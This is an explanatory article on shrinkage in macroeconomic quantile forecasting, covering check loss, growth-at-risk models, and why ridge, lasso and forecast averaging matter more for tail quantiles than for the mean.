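# Shrinkage in Macroeconomic Quantile Forecasting with Many Predictors

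## Quantile forecasts and how they are scored

A quantile forecast gives the level that an economic outcome will fall below with a given probability. For example, it might give a 5% chance that GDP growth over the next four quarters will be below −1%. Economists make such forecasts for growth, inflation and unemployment, often with quantile regression, which is related to ordinary least squares but predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its mean. Quantile regression is easy to run with a handful of predictors but becomes unreliable with dozens or hundreds of them and only a few hundred months or quarters of data. One common remedy is shrinkage, a family of techniques that constrain the estimated coefficients so that they are less sensitive to noise in the data.

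Suppose a central bank's staff forecast growth of 2% for next year. That number describes the centre of the range of outcomes but not its width, so it doesn't show how bad the year could plausibly get. In a calm year, there might be a 5% chance of growth below 0.5%. In a year when banks have stopped lending, there might be the same chance of growth below −3%, even if the central forecast has hardly moved. Policymakers care about this difference. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, commonly discusses the balance of risks around its forecast, according to *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

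### Quantile regression and the check loss

Let $x_t$ be the list of things the bank knows in quarter t, such as current growth and the state of credit markets, and let $y_{t+h}$ be growth h quarters later. The τ quantile of $y_{t+h}$ given $x_t$ is the number q that satisfies

$$P(y_{t+h} \le q \mid x_t) = \tau.$$

In the bank's case τ is 0.05 and h is 4. The quantile is conditional: when $x_t$ changes, q may change with it. Linear quantile regression assumes that q is a weighted sum of the predictors,

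$$y_{t+h} = x_t'\beta_\tau + \varepsilon_{\tau,t+h}, \qquad q = x_t'\beta_\tau,$$

where $x_t$ includes a constant. The subscript on β is the whole attraction of the method. Each quantile gets its own coefficients, so tight credit can drag down the 5% line a long way and leave the 95% line where it was. Forecasters usually fit a separate regression for each horizon as well.

Least squares finds its coefficients by making the sum of squared errors small. Quantile regression replaces the square with the check loss, also called pinball or tick loss. With the error u defined as outcome minus forecast, the loss is

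$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - 1\{u<0\}),$$

where the term in braces equals 1 if the outcome fell below the forecast and 0 otherwise. Take τ = 0.05. If the forecast was one point above the outcome, u is −1 and the loss is 0.95. If the forecast was one point below the outcome, the loss is 0.05. Being too high costs nineteen times as much as being too low by the same amount, which pushes the forecast down until outcomes rarely land beneath it.

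The total loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes fall below the forecast line. Suppose 5 of 100 past quarters lie below a candidate line and 95 lie above it. Raising the line slightly adds 0.95 to the loss per unit of the move for each quarter below and subtracts 0.05 for each quarter above. Both changes total 4.75, so the move does not reduce the loss. If 10 quarters were below the line, lowering it would reduce the loss. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) makes the same argument with calculus: the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast q is F(q) − τ, where F is the distribution function of the outcome, and it is zero at the τ quantile.

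When the model includes predictors, the number of observations below the fitted plane is only approximately τn, where n is the sample size. A plane with p coefficients typically passes through p of the observations, and Koenker shows that the number strictly below it must lie between τn − p and τn. With 200 quarters, three coefficients and τ = 0.05, between 7 and 10 observations fall below the plane.

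Fitting lines by minimizing absolute errors dates from the eighteenth century and is older than least squares, but for two hundred years the method covered only the median, the case in which errors on both sides count equally. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended it to every other quantile and worked out the large-sample distribution of the estimates. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, illustrated the method with data on CEO pay, food spending and infant birthweight. Such data can run to many thousands of records, but sixty years of macroeconomic history provide only 240 quarterly observations, and researchers cannot collect more.

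### Scores and tests

The check loss is also used to evaluate forecasts. The quantile score is the average check loss over outcomes that were not used in estimation, and lower scores are better. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier econometric advice to use the same loss for estimation and evaluation.

A made-up run of twenty quarters shows what the score rewards. Growth is 2% in nineteen of them and −3% in one. Three forecasters each issue a 5% quantile:

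| Forecaster | Forecast | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10% every quarter | 0.588 |
| B | −1% every quarter | 0.238 |
| C | −1% normally, −4% in the bad quarter | 0.145 |

A scores worst even though growth never falls below its line, because the line is so far below ordinary outcomes that it adds a penalty every quarter. C scores better than B because it predicts the bad quarter.

Studies usually report a relative score, which is one method's quantile score divided by a benchmark's. C's relative score against B is 0.61, so C's quantile score is 39% lower than B's. The benchmark is typically unpenalised quantile regression, which applies no shrinkage. The choice of benchmark matters because a poor one lowers every method's relative score and so makes them all look better.

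A bank that cares about bad outcomes generally may not want to stake everything on one value of τ. The continuous ranked probability score grades an entire forecast distribution, and it amounts to adding up quantile scores over all values of τ. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed weighted versions that emphasise one region and remain proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest beliefs. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, compute the quantile-weighted version as

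$$\frac{2}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J-1} v(\tau_j)\,QS_{\tau_j}, \qquad \tau_j = j/J,$$

where QS is the quantile score and J is 10. The weight v is (1 − τ)² for a focus on the left tail, τ² for the right tail and τ(1 − τ) for the centre. With the left-tail weights the 0.10 quantile counts 81 times as much as the 0.90 quantile. The grid runs from 0.10 to 0.90, though, so even the left-tail version contains nothing about the 5% quantile, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

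One method may have a lower average loss than another by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between the two methods' losses in each period, averages it, and divides by the standard error of that average. A ratio far from zero suggests that the difference would persist in another sample. Carriero and colleagues use a one-sided version, in which the alternative hypothesis is that a given method beats unpenalised quantile regression. At longer horizons, forecasts cover overlapping years and their errors tend to be correlated, so the standard error has to account for this.

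The losses of B and C are identical in nineteen quarters and differ by 1.85 in the twentieth. Ignoring any correlation over time, the test ratio is exactly 1, below the value of about 1.64 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A 39% improvement would be enormous in this literature, but this one is not significant because all of it came from a single quarter. Real comparisons are less extreme, but tail scores still depend heavily on a few recessions, so a large gain can be statistically insignificant.

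### Forecasting without hindsight

Forecast scores mean little unless each forecast uses only what the forecaster could have known at the time. The standard approach is to move through past data one period at a time, forecasting from the data up to that point. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) made this exercise familiar in work on growth risks with *Vulnerable Growth*, and their 2016 working-paper version describes the steps. They estimated their model on data from 1973 to the end of 1992 and used it to forecast growth in the first quarter of 1993 and, separately, over the year to the end of 1993. Then they added the next quarter's data, re-estimated everything and forecast again, repeating this through 2015.

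That is a recursive scheme, in which the estimation sample always starts at the same date and keeps growing. A rolling scheme drops the oldest quarter each time a new one arrives, so the sample length stays fixed. Rolling estimation adapts faster if the economy's behaviour changes, but it uses fewer observations, which is a serious drawback with many predictors. Carriero and colleagues use the recursive scheme for their main results, with forecasts that start in 1985. As checks, they also use rolling windows of about 55 quarters for GDP growth and about 87 for unemployment and inflation, and a still shorter window of 40 quarters.

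Replays of this sort still slightly overstate how accurate the forecasts would have been at the time. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first release, and Adrian and colleagues used the final revised figures throughout, which nobody had in 1993. Revisions affect every method in a comparison, so they probably distort rankings less than they distort absolute accuracy.

### Growth at risk, and the appetite for more predictors

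Adrian and colleagues applied this exercise to a very small model, which predicts US GDP growth from a constant, the latest growth rate and one index of financial conditions, the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI). Its best-known result is that when financial conditions tighten, the low quantiles of future growth drop sharply and the high quantiles barely move. Tight conditions are associated with both a lower centre and a wider spread of future growth, and these two effects add up below the median and roughly cancel above it.

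Current growth, by contrast, helped to forecast the median, but its coefficients hardly varied across quantiles, so it carried little information specific to the tails. An economist who looked only at average growth would have had no strong reason to suspect this difference between the two predictors.

The result also held in the replay, where the model was estimated at each date using only the data up to then. The resulting 5% quantile was nearly identical to the full-sample estimate, even around the 2007–09 crisis, when the earlier data contained nothing comparable.

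The phrase "growth at risk" spread along with the model. Liberty Street Economics used it for the expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Most forecasting studies now use it for the low quantile itself, usually the 5th or 10th percentile.

One reason to use more than two predictors is that the NFCI's weights are designed to summarise financial conditions. They may not be good for forecasting the worst 5% of GDP outcomes, let alone the worst 5% of outcomes for unemployment. The small model already uses a great deal of data, since the NFCI is a weighted average of 105 measures covering money markets, debt and equity markets and the banking system. When Adrian and colleagues tried individual series such as credit spreads (the extra yield on riskier bonds) and stock market volatility, the quantiles responded most to the overall index. This supports pooling many series but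 leaves open how to weight them.

Other studies have found that broad indexes of economic activity, credit spreads and the growth of credit relative to GDP also help to predict downturns. Carriero and colleagues draw on these studies. One of their GDP models adds eight such indicators to lagged growth, and another has 29 predictors in total. Chi and colleagues use 130 predictors for monthly unemployment. Researchers have also extended growth at risk to inflation and unemployment. For unemployment, the main concern is a sharp rise, so the quantile of interest is 0.90 or 0.95.

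Much of the data for this work comes from two free databases that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. FRED-MD is monthly. McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, describe it as 128 standard US series starting in January 1959 and claim little novelty for it. It was meant to give researchers the same large dataset, so that differences in data are less likely to explain why two papers disagree. FRED-QD is the quarterly companion, and its April 2019 edition has 248 variables and 240 quarters, according to RDocumentation's *fred_qd*.

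Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis handle revisions and changes in definitions, according to the databases' official page, *FRED-MD and FRED-QD*. The page also offers an archive of past monthly editions, starting in August 1999 for FRED-MD and May 2018 for FRED-QD. Researchers can use these editions to simulate past forecasts with the data forecasters had at the time, at least for recent decades.

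### Overfitting and shrinkage

The FRED-QD file has more columns than rows. A quantile regression with as many coefficients as observations can pass through every data point. Its check loss in the estimation sample is then zero at every τ, and the 5% and 95% lines coincide, so the fit is useless as a description of risk. The coefficients also reflect events peculiar to those 240 quarters, such as a strike or a hurricane, which will then affect the next forecast.

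This is overfitting, and it begins long before the number of predictors reaches the number of observations. Each additional predictor may add real information, but it also makes it easier for the regression to fit noise, and the in-sample fit improves either way.

Shrinkage is any method that restrains estimated coefficients, usually by pulling them toward zero, to reduce their sampling noise. This introduces some bias, but the estimates can still be more accurate overall. For example, if a predictor's true coefficient is 0.5 and estimates from a short sample scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, their average squared error is 1. Halving every estimate makes them too low by 0.25 on average but reduces their standard deviation to 0.5. The average squared error falls to 0.25² + 0.5², or about 0.31, a reduction of more than two thirds.

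If the true coefficient had been 3, the same halving would have given an expected squared error of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, far worse than leaving the estimate alone. Because of this bias–variance trade-off, shrinkage helps when the signal in each coefficient is small relative to the noise, as is normal with a hundred macroeconomic predictors, and hurts when a strong predictor is shrunk as much as the weak ones. Estimates are also noisier at extreme quantiles, because fewer observations are informative there.

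Shrinkage methods differ in how they choose which coefficients to shrink and by how much. Some add a penalty to the check loss, and others place a Bayesian prior on the coefficients. Carriero and colleagues point out that averaging many small forecasts or compressing the predictors into a common factor can count as shrinkage too. For penalties, a single number λ sets the strength. Setting λ = 0 gives unpenalised quantile regression. As λ grows without limit, the coefficients on the predictors all go to zero, and the forecast for every quarter becomes the historical quantile, such as the growth rate that the economy fell below in 5% of past quarters. That forecast has little noise but uses no information about the present.

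In-sample fit cannot be used to choose λ between these extremes, because it always favours λ = 0. Carriero and colleagues choose a new penalty strength at each forecast date, using the value that would have given the best quantile score up to then. Chi and colleagues try 40 penalty strengths on forecasts for the years up to 1999, keep the one with the lowest check loss, and use it for all forecasts from 2000 onward. Only the later forecasts count as a test, because the earlier scores benefit from λ having been chosen on those same outcomes.

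## Why shrinkage should matter more for tail quantiles than for the mean

Few observations are informative about the tails, so tail coefficients are noisier than the coefficients of a regression for the mean. The extra noise reduces forecast accuracy more, and the best response is to shrink the coefficients further. If the errors are normally distributed, we can quantify each step of this argument. But macroeconomic errors aren't normal, and some of the forecasting evidence fits the argument badly.

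### Noisier coefficients

Suppose that the errors in a regression are independent of each other and of the predictors, and that they all have the same distribution, with variance σ². In a large sample of T periods, the least-squares coefficients then have variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,Q^{-1},$$

where Q is the average of $x_t x_t'$ and measures how much the predictors vary and how closely they move together. Chernozhukov (2005), in *Extremal quantile regression*, gives the equivalent formula for quantile regression,

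$$\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{f^2}\,Q^{-1},$$

where f is the density of the errors at their τ quantile. A high density means that many outcomes fall close to the quantile line.

Both formulas contain T and Q, so the sample size and the correlations among predictors cancel, and the comparison reduces to τ(1 − τ)/f² against σ². Moving from the median to the 5% quantile lowers τ(1 − τ) from 0.25 to 0.0475, which alone would make the tail easier to estimate. But with normal errors of variance 1, the density f falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and because it is squared, the ratio rises. Density matters because quantile regression positions its line by the share of observations below it. Where observations are sparse, the line can move a long way before that share changes much.

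With normal errors, a median regression coefficient has 1.57 times the variance of the least-squares coefficient. The ratio rises to 2.92 at τ = 0.10, 4.47 at τ = 0.05 and 13.9 at τ = 0.01, and is the same at the matching quantiles in the upper tail. An economist would need almost 180 years of data to estimate the 5% coefficients as precisely as least squares estimates the mean coefficients from 40 years.

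### From noisy coefficients to worse forecasts

Suppose that an estimated quantile misses the true one by δ. Differentiating the expected check loss twice with respect to the forecast gives the density f, so a small miss raises the expected loss by about ½fδ². The average of δ² is kτ(1 − τ)/(Tf²), where k is the number of coefficients including the constant. Combining the two gives an expected rise in loss of

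$$\frac{k\,\tau(1-\tau)}{2Tf}.$$

To express this as a percentage, divide it by the loss that a forecaster would incur even with perfect knowledge of the quantile. With normal errors of variance 1, f is φ, the standard normal density at the quantile, and the unavoidable loss also happens to equal φ. The proportional rise is therefore

$$\frac{k\,\tau(1-\tau)}{2T\varphi^2}.$$

Estimation error raises the expected squared error of a mean forecast by a proportion k/T, and so raises its root mean squared error by about k/(2T). For a quantile forecast, the proportional rise in check loss is k/(2T) times the variance ratio, so the ratios of 1.57 and 4.47 also apply to forecast losses.

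With 30 coefficients, as in the largest GDP model of Carriero and colleagues, and 160 quarters of data, estimation error raises the expected check loss by 42% at τ = 0.05, 27% at τ = 0.10 and 15% at the median. It raises the root mean squared error for the mean by about 9%. If the growth errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.9 points and the estimated 5% quantile by about 1.8.

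These increases are percentages of the unavoidable loss. When the errors have variance 1, the absolute increase in check loss is slightly smaller at the 5% quantile than at the median (0.043 against 0.059). The percentage increase is larger in the tail because the unavoidable loss there is only 0.10, compared with 0.40 at the median. Relative scores therefore show the tail problem clearly, whereas an unweighted continuous ranked probability score, which adds up absolute losses, mostly reflects the centre of the distribution.

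The 42% is rough, because the approximation assumes that k/T is small, and 30/160 is not. For least squares with normally distributed predictors, the exact increase in root mean squared error is about 11% rather than 9%. The 42% for the tail is much less reliable than the 9% for least squares. A 5% quantile plane with 30 coefficients typically passes through 30 of the 160 observations and has at most 8 strictly below it, so there is little reason to trust a large-sample formula.

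Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out one consequence of having many predictors relative to observations. They studied a linear model with normally distributed predictors, in which quantile regression has the right functional form and more data than coefficients. Their result for upper quantiles has a mirror image for lower ones: outcomes fall below the fitted τ quantile with a probability of about

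$$\tau + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tau\right)\frac{k}{T}.$$

With 30 coefficients and 160 quarters, growth would fall below the estimated 5% quantile about 13% of the time. This bias is zero at the median. The approximation behind these results holds for any error distribution when the ratio of coefficients to quarters, k/T, is small.

Errors in the slopes cause most of the bias, because they put the estimated quantile too high in some quarters and too low in others. In the lower tail, density rises toward the centre, so raising the estimate adds more outcomes below it than lowering it by the same amount removes. The two errors therefore don't cancel in the tail, although they do around the centre of a symmetric distribution.

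Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated the 90% quantile with 300 observations and normal errors. With one predictor, new outcomes exceeded the fitted line about 10% of the time, as they should. The bias was visible at 15 and 30 predictors, and with 90 predictors outcomes exceeded the line more than twice as often as intended. The formula of Bai and colleagues gives 22% for 90 predictors, which is consistent with the simulation.

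Gibbs and colleagues then tried to repair the forecasts by aiming at a more extreme quantile than the one they wanted. This worked up to about one predictor per ten observations. Beyond that, even aiming at nearly the 100% quantile left the forecasts too low. To restore the intended coverage, they had to add a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients by penalising their squares. Using the penalty without adjusting the target quantile typically shrank the coefficients too much. Coefficient estimates were most accurate when they tuned both together.

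### How far to shrink

Suppose that an estimate has variance V around a true coefficient β, and a forecaster multiplies it by some number c between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is

$$(1-c)^2\beta^2 + c^2V,$$

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the remaining noise. The error is smallest when

$$c = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+V},$$

and this choice removes a share V/(β² + V) of the original squared error. For a coefficient of 0.5 with a sampling variance of 1, the best multiplier is 0.2, so halving the estimate helps but doesn't go far enough.

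If β² is 1 and V is 0.5 for least squares, the best multiplier is 0.67. At the 5% quantile of the same data, V is 4.47 times as large and the best multiplier drops to 0.31. The table lists these figures beside the earlier ones, all for normal errors.

| | Mean | Median | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient variance relative to least squares | 1 | 1.57 | 2.92 | 4.47 |
| Approximate rise in loss, k = 30 and T = 160 | 9% | 15% | 27% | 42% |
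| Best multiplier, β² = 1 and least-squares V = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Squared coefficient error removed | 33% | 44% | 59% | 69% |

The loss row uses root mean squared error for the mean and check loss for the quantiles. The last row is an upper bound, because forecasters don't know β and have to choose the amount of shrinkage from the data. That choice is harder in the tail, where a few recessions dominate the scores.

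### How few observations count

*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016), a survey of methods for extreme quantiles, measures the shortage of tail data by τT/k. For example, if the predictors are dummy variables that divide the sample into k equal groups, each coefficient is the τ quantile of one group, and only about τT/k of that group's observations lie below it.

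With continuous predictors, Chernozhukov and colleagues consider ordinary quantile regression inference doubtful when this ratio is below 15 to 20. Below that threshold, they recommend methods from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, minima and other rare events. The threshold originally comes from simulated confidence intervals in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009).

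Growth-at-risk regressions fall far short of a ratio τT/d of 15, where T is the number of observations and d is the number of coefficients. The model of Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone has three coefficients, including the constant, so with 40 years of quarterly data and τ = 0.05 the ratio is about 2.7. Reaching 15 would take 225 years of data. With 30 coefficients and the same 40 years, the ratio is 0.27, and Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that estimates can be very inaccurate when it is below 1. For such cases they suggest estimating a less extreme quantile and extrapolating into the tail, assuming that the tail follows a power law.

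The 15-to-20 rule concerns confidence intervals, so a ratio of 2.7 suggests that the normal approximation may understate the uncertainty about tail coefficients, but it doesn't prove that a forecast is bad. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrated this with Citigroup's daily stock returns from 2009 to 2015, using seven coefficients and 1,738 observations, far more data than macroeconomists have. Confidence intervals from the normal approximation closely matched those from extreme value theory in the centre of the distribution but were often narrower in the tails, especially below τ = 0.05.

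The extreme value results also assume that extreme events don't cluster in time. But bad quarters for growth cluster in recessions, and annual growth rates calculated every quarter overlap. The worst 8 of 160 quarters may come from only two or three recessions, in which case even τT overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### When errors aren't normal

The argument so far might suggest that every quantile is harder to estimate than the mean. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp central peak and fatter tails than the normal, is a counterexample. For quantiles up to the median, the variance ratio with Laplace errors is

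$$\frac{1-\tau}{2\tau}.$$

With Laplace errors, the variance of quantile regression coefficients relative to least squares is 0.5 at the median and 9.5 at τ = 0.05. Coefficients are more precise than those for the mean at every quantile between one third and two thirds, but in the tails they are less precise than they would be with normal errors. With 30 coefficients and 160 quarters, the proportional rise in check loss is about 54% at the 5% quantile and about 9% at the median, where it matches the rise in loss for the mean. The argument that shrinkage matters more therefore applies to the tails, not to quantile regression in general.

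The median's advantage depends on having few predictors. *Robustness in sparse linear models* (2015) confirms the classical result that, in small models, median regression is only about 2/π as efficient as least squares with normal errors (the inverse of the 1.57 above) but more efficient with Laplace errors. *On Bayesian robust regression with diverging number of predictors* (2015) reports that least squares becomes more efficient even with Laplace errors once there are more than about 0.3 predictors per observation. In a sample of 160 quarters, that is about 48 predictors, far fewer than FRED-QD contains.

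Real data contain more extreme outliers than either distribution would usually produce. Chi and colleagues found that least squares forecasts of unemployment became erratic after the COVID-19 outbreak, while forecasts based on the check loss remained plausible. Least squares squares the errors, so a very large error can strongly influence the coefficients, a problem the check loss avoids. At such times, a mean forecast may need shrinkage as much as a tail forecast does.

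The variance formulas also assume that predictors shift the whole distribution of outcomes without changing its width. If that were true, the slopes would be the same at every quantile, and a forecaster wouldn't need separate tail regressions. They could add the 5% quantile of past errors to a least-squares forecast.

Ji, Lee and Rabe-Hesketh (2024), in *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data*, use a simple example in which the spread does change:

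$$y = 2 + 2x + (1 + 0.3x)\varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard normal. The slope is 2 at the median, 1.62 at the 10% quantile and 2.38 at the 90% quantile. The general variance formula for such cases weights each observation by the density at its own quantile, so the ratio of tail to mean variance depends on the predictors and is no longer exactly 4.47. Low density in the tail still pushes it up. The example also raises the question of where to shrink. If tail slopes are close to central slopes, pulling them toward the central slopes may work better than pulling them toward zero.

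### Weak signal

The best multiplier, β²/(β² + V), falls when β is small as well as when the noise is large. If the predictors barely affect a tail, its coefficients should therefore be shrunk heavily even if they are estimated fairly precisely.

Chi and colleagues found an asymmetry of this kind in monthly changes in US unemployment. They indexed each model by how much its fitted forecasts varied within the estimation sample relative to a model with no penalty, so 0 means a constant forecast and 1 means no shrinkage. The best index was between about 0 and 0.2 for the lower quantiles, which describe unusually good months for employment, and between about 0.2 and 0.4 for the upper quantiles, which describe sharp rises in unemployment.

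Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to their predictors containing more information about rises in unemployment than about falls. Noise doesn't easily explain it. With symmetric errors, the 5% and 95% quantiles are equally hard to estimate. Unemployment tends to jump in recessions and drift down afterwards, so the upper tail is probably noisier, which alone would call for more shrinkage. If Chi and colleagues are right, this tail, which policymakers worry about most, may need less shrinkage than its noise suggests.

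### Two awkward findings

Carriero and colleagues use the 15-to-20 rule to motivate shrinkage, and they also tried the extreme value methods that the rule calls for. These methods correct for the bias that estimates of extreme quantiles tend to have in small samples. The correction changed some coefficients, but the forecasts were very similar to those from unpenalised quantile regression. They add that its effect could be larger further into the tail than the 5% and 95% quantiles they studied.

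This weakens the case for treating a low τT/k as evidence of bad forecasts. It weakens the case for shrinkage less, because a bias correction isn't designed to reduce noise in the coefficients. If noise is the main problem, correcting the bias should change little, and that is what happened.

Carriero and colleagues also checked whether shrinkage was stronger in the tails. They estimated Bayesian quantile regressions with a prior centred on zero, which pulls the coefficients toward zero, and found no consistent pattern across quantiles. In some cases the tail coefficients were larger in absolute value than the central ones, with smaller estimated uncertainty. When they let the data determine the tightness of the prior, the tightness varied considerably over time but was broadly similar across quantiles.

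One possible reason is that some predictors really do have larger effects in the tails, as financial conditions seem to have on growth. Another lies in how Bayesian quantile regression weighs the data against the prior. The method needs a probability model for the errors, and the usual choice is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, because maximising its likelihood is equivalent to minimising the check loss. Ji and colleagues stress that this is a working device and not a realistic description of the data. Its scale parameter, s, governs how much weight the data get. Without an informative prior, the uncertainty that the model assigns to the coefficients is approximately

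$$\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{s}{f}\,Q^{-1}.$$

The maximum-likelihood value of s is the average check loss. With normal errors of variance 1, both that loss and the density f equal φ, so s/f is 1 at every quantile. The model therefore gives the 5% coefficients no more variance than the median ones, although their true sampling variance is almost three times as large. A prior of fixed width then shrinks the coefficients about equally at every quantile. This may explain part of what Carriero and colleagues found. It is also a reason to be wary of the apparent precision of their tail coefficients, since in earlier simulations cited by Ji and colleagues, intervals from this model often failed to contain the true value at the stated rate.

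Equal shrinkage can still improve tail estimates more than mean estimates. In the example with β² = 1, if the prior multiplies every estimate by 0.67, the best value for the mean, the squared error of the least-squares coefficient falls by a third, from 0.5 to 0.33. The squared error at the 5% quantile falls by half, from 2.23 to 1.10, although a multiplier of 0.31 would have reduced it to 0.69. The lack of extra shrinkage in the tails is therefore compatible with larger gains there, but it may mean that tail forecasts could be more accurate than a common prior setting allows.

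### Comparisons on the same data

A direct test would be to forecast the mean and several quantiles of the same variable, using the same predictors and dates, and measure how much shrinkage improves each forecast. Few studies seem to have done this. Chi and colleagues came close by training models for both the mean and seven quantiles, but their tables of losses at different degrees of shrinkage cover only the quantiles.

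Those tables at least allow a comparison between the median and the tails. In the linear models, going from no shrinkage to the best degree of shrinkage reduced the loss on data from 2000 onward by about 18% at the median, 47% at τ = 0.05 and 45% at τ = 0.95. Choosing the best degree in hindsight exaggerates all three gains, but they are larger in the tails, as the noise argument implies.

The pattern was different in the smallest GDP model of Carriero and colleagues, which had only lagged growth and financial conditions as predictors. A ridge penalty improved forecasts of the middle quantiles by 6% to 9%, while the choice of method made little difference in the tails. With three coefficients and 160 quarters, estimation noise should worsen forecasts by only about 1.5% at the median and 4% at the 5% quantile, so noise of the kind in these formulas probably explains little of that improvement.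 Smaller coefficients could also forecast better if the relationship between the predictors and growth changes over time.

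## Ways to shrink a quantile regression

Penalties, forecast averages, common factors and Bayesian priors can all shrink a quantile regression, and these methods overlap. For example, a ridge penalty is equivalent to one kind of prior, and partial quantile regression is close to averaging with one extra coefficient. The methods differ in their assumptions about the predictors, such as whether a few have large effects or many have small ones.

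### Penalties on the check loss

Carriero and colleagues write quantile regression with a ridge penalty as

$$\min_{\beta_\tau}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T-h}\rho_\tau(y_{t+h}-x_t'\beta_\tau)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_{\tau,i}^2 .$$

Ridge restrains large coefficients strongly but small ones barely at all. Raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.005λ to the penalty, while raising it from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.105λ. Ridge therefore leaves almost every predictor with a small but nonzero coefficient.

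The lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values, giving λΣ|β|. Increasing a coefficient's magnitude by 0.1 now adds 0.1λ to the penalty, whatever its starting size. A predictor gets a non-zero coefficient only if moving the coefficient slightly away from zero lowers the check loss by more than λ per unit. Many predictors don't meet this condition, so the lasso drops them from the regression.

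The elastic net uses both penalties, each with its own strength:

$$\sum_{t}\rho_\tau(y_{t+h}-x_t'\beta_\tau)+\lambda_L\sum_i|\beta_{\tau,i}|+\lambda_R\sum_i\beta_{\tau,i}^2 .$$

Kohns and Szendrei (2024), in *Horseshoe prior Bayesian quantile regression*, describe the elastic net as useful when predictors are correlated or when many of them matter. Consider two identical credit spreads with a combined coefficient of 1. Ridge splits the coefficient evenly because it penalises the sum of squares, and 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1² + 0². The lasso penalty is 1 however the two spreads share the coefficient. If the spreads are only nearly identical, chance variation in the data determines which one the lasso keeps, and the choice can change when a new quarter is added. The ridge part of the elastic net favours an even split, while the lasso part still removes weak predictors.

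All these penalties depend on the predictors' units. If a researcher measures a spread in basis points instead of percentage points, its coefficient becomes 100 times smaller and its ridge penalty 10,000 times smaller, so the penalty barely shrinks it. Researchers normally avoid this by dividing each predictor by its standard deviation before estimation.

The sum in the formula covers all k coefficients, including the constant, but software usually exempts the constant from the penalty. Penalizing it would pull a 5% quantile of, say, −2% toward zero, and there is no reason to expect the 5% quantile of growth to be zero.

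### Choosing the penalty on past forecasts

Carriero and colleagues choose λ afresh at each forecast date, using past quantile scores. At date t, and for a horizon of h quarters, the procedure works like this:

1. List some candidate values of λ.
2. For each candidate and each earlier date r, estimate the regression on the data up to r and forecast the quantile for r + h.
3. Average the check loss over the forecasts whose outcomes are known by date t, which means those made at t − h or earlier.
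4. Take the candidate with the lowest average, re-estimate the regression on all the data up to t, and make the new forecast.

Step 3 introduces a delay. Someone forecasting growth a year ahead at the end of 2008 can score only the forecasts made up to the end of 2007. If the crisis has changed how much shrinkage works best, the choice of λ will take at least a year to reflect it. The choice is also noisy in the tails. Among 60 past forecasts of the 5% quantile, only about three outcomes should fall below the forecast, and those three can determine which λ scores best.

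*Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer, 2024) uses hv-block cross-validation, which gets more test cases out of the same history. This method holds out a block of consecutive quarters, discards a few quarters on either side, estimates the model on the rest and scores it on the block, then moves the block along and repeats. It discards the quarters on either side because neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so a model estimated right up to the edge of the block would score too well.

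Cross-validation of this kind uses later quarters when testing forecasts of earlier ones. This isn't looking ahead as long as it uses no data from after the forecast date. But it assumes that the relationship between predictors and outcome stayed much the same throughout the sample, whereas scoring past forecasts in sequence penalises a model that adapts badly to change.

### Averaging one-predictor regressions

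The simplest alternative has no λ at all. For each of J indicators, Carriero and colleagues run a quantile regression on a constant, the lagged outcome and that indicator alone. They then average the forecasts with equal weights:

$$\hat q_{\tau,t+h}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}x_{j,t}'\hat\beta_{j,\tau}.$$

Each regression has only three coefficients, so none overfits badly, and adding a hundredth indicator doesn't make the other ninety-nine noisier.

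Averaging the one-predictor forecasts is a form of shrinkage. The average is a linear forecast that uses all J indicators, and the coefficient on each indicator is its one-predictor slope divided by J. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the one-predictor slope is roughly what a full regression would give, so averaging with eight indicators cuts each coefficient to about an eighth of its size in the full regression. The constant and the lagged outcome appear in every regression, so averaging doesn't shrink their coefficients.

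Dividing by eight would usually be far too much shrinkage, but macroeconomic indicators are correlated, and a regression on one of them picks up part of the effect of the others. Suppose that the data are jointly normal, that every pair of indicators has correlation r, and that all have the same true coefficient. Leaving aside the lagged outcome, averaging then multiplies each coefficient by

$$\frac{1+(J-1)r}{J}.$$

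With eight indicators, the multiplier rises from 0.13 when r is 0 to 0.56 when r is 0.5 and 0.91 when r is 0.9. Averaging heavily shrinks what is specific to each indicator but leaves what they share almost unchanged.

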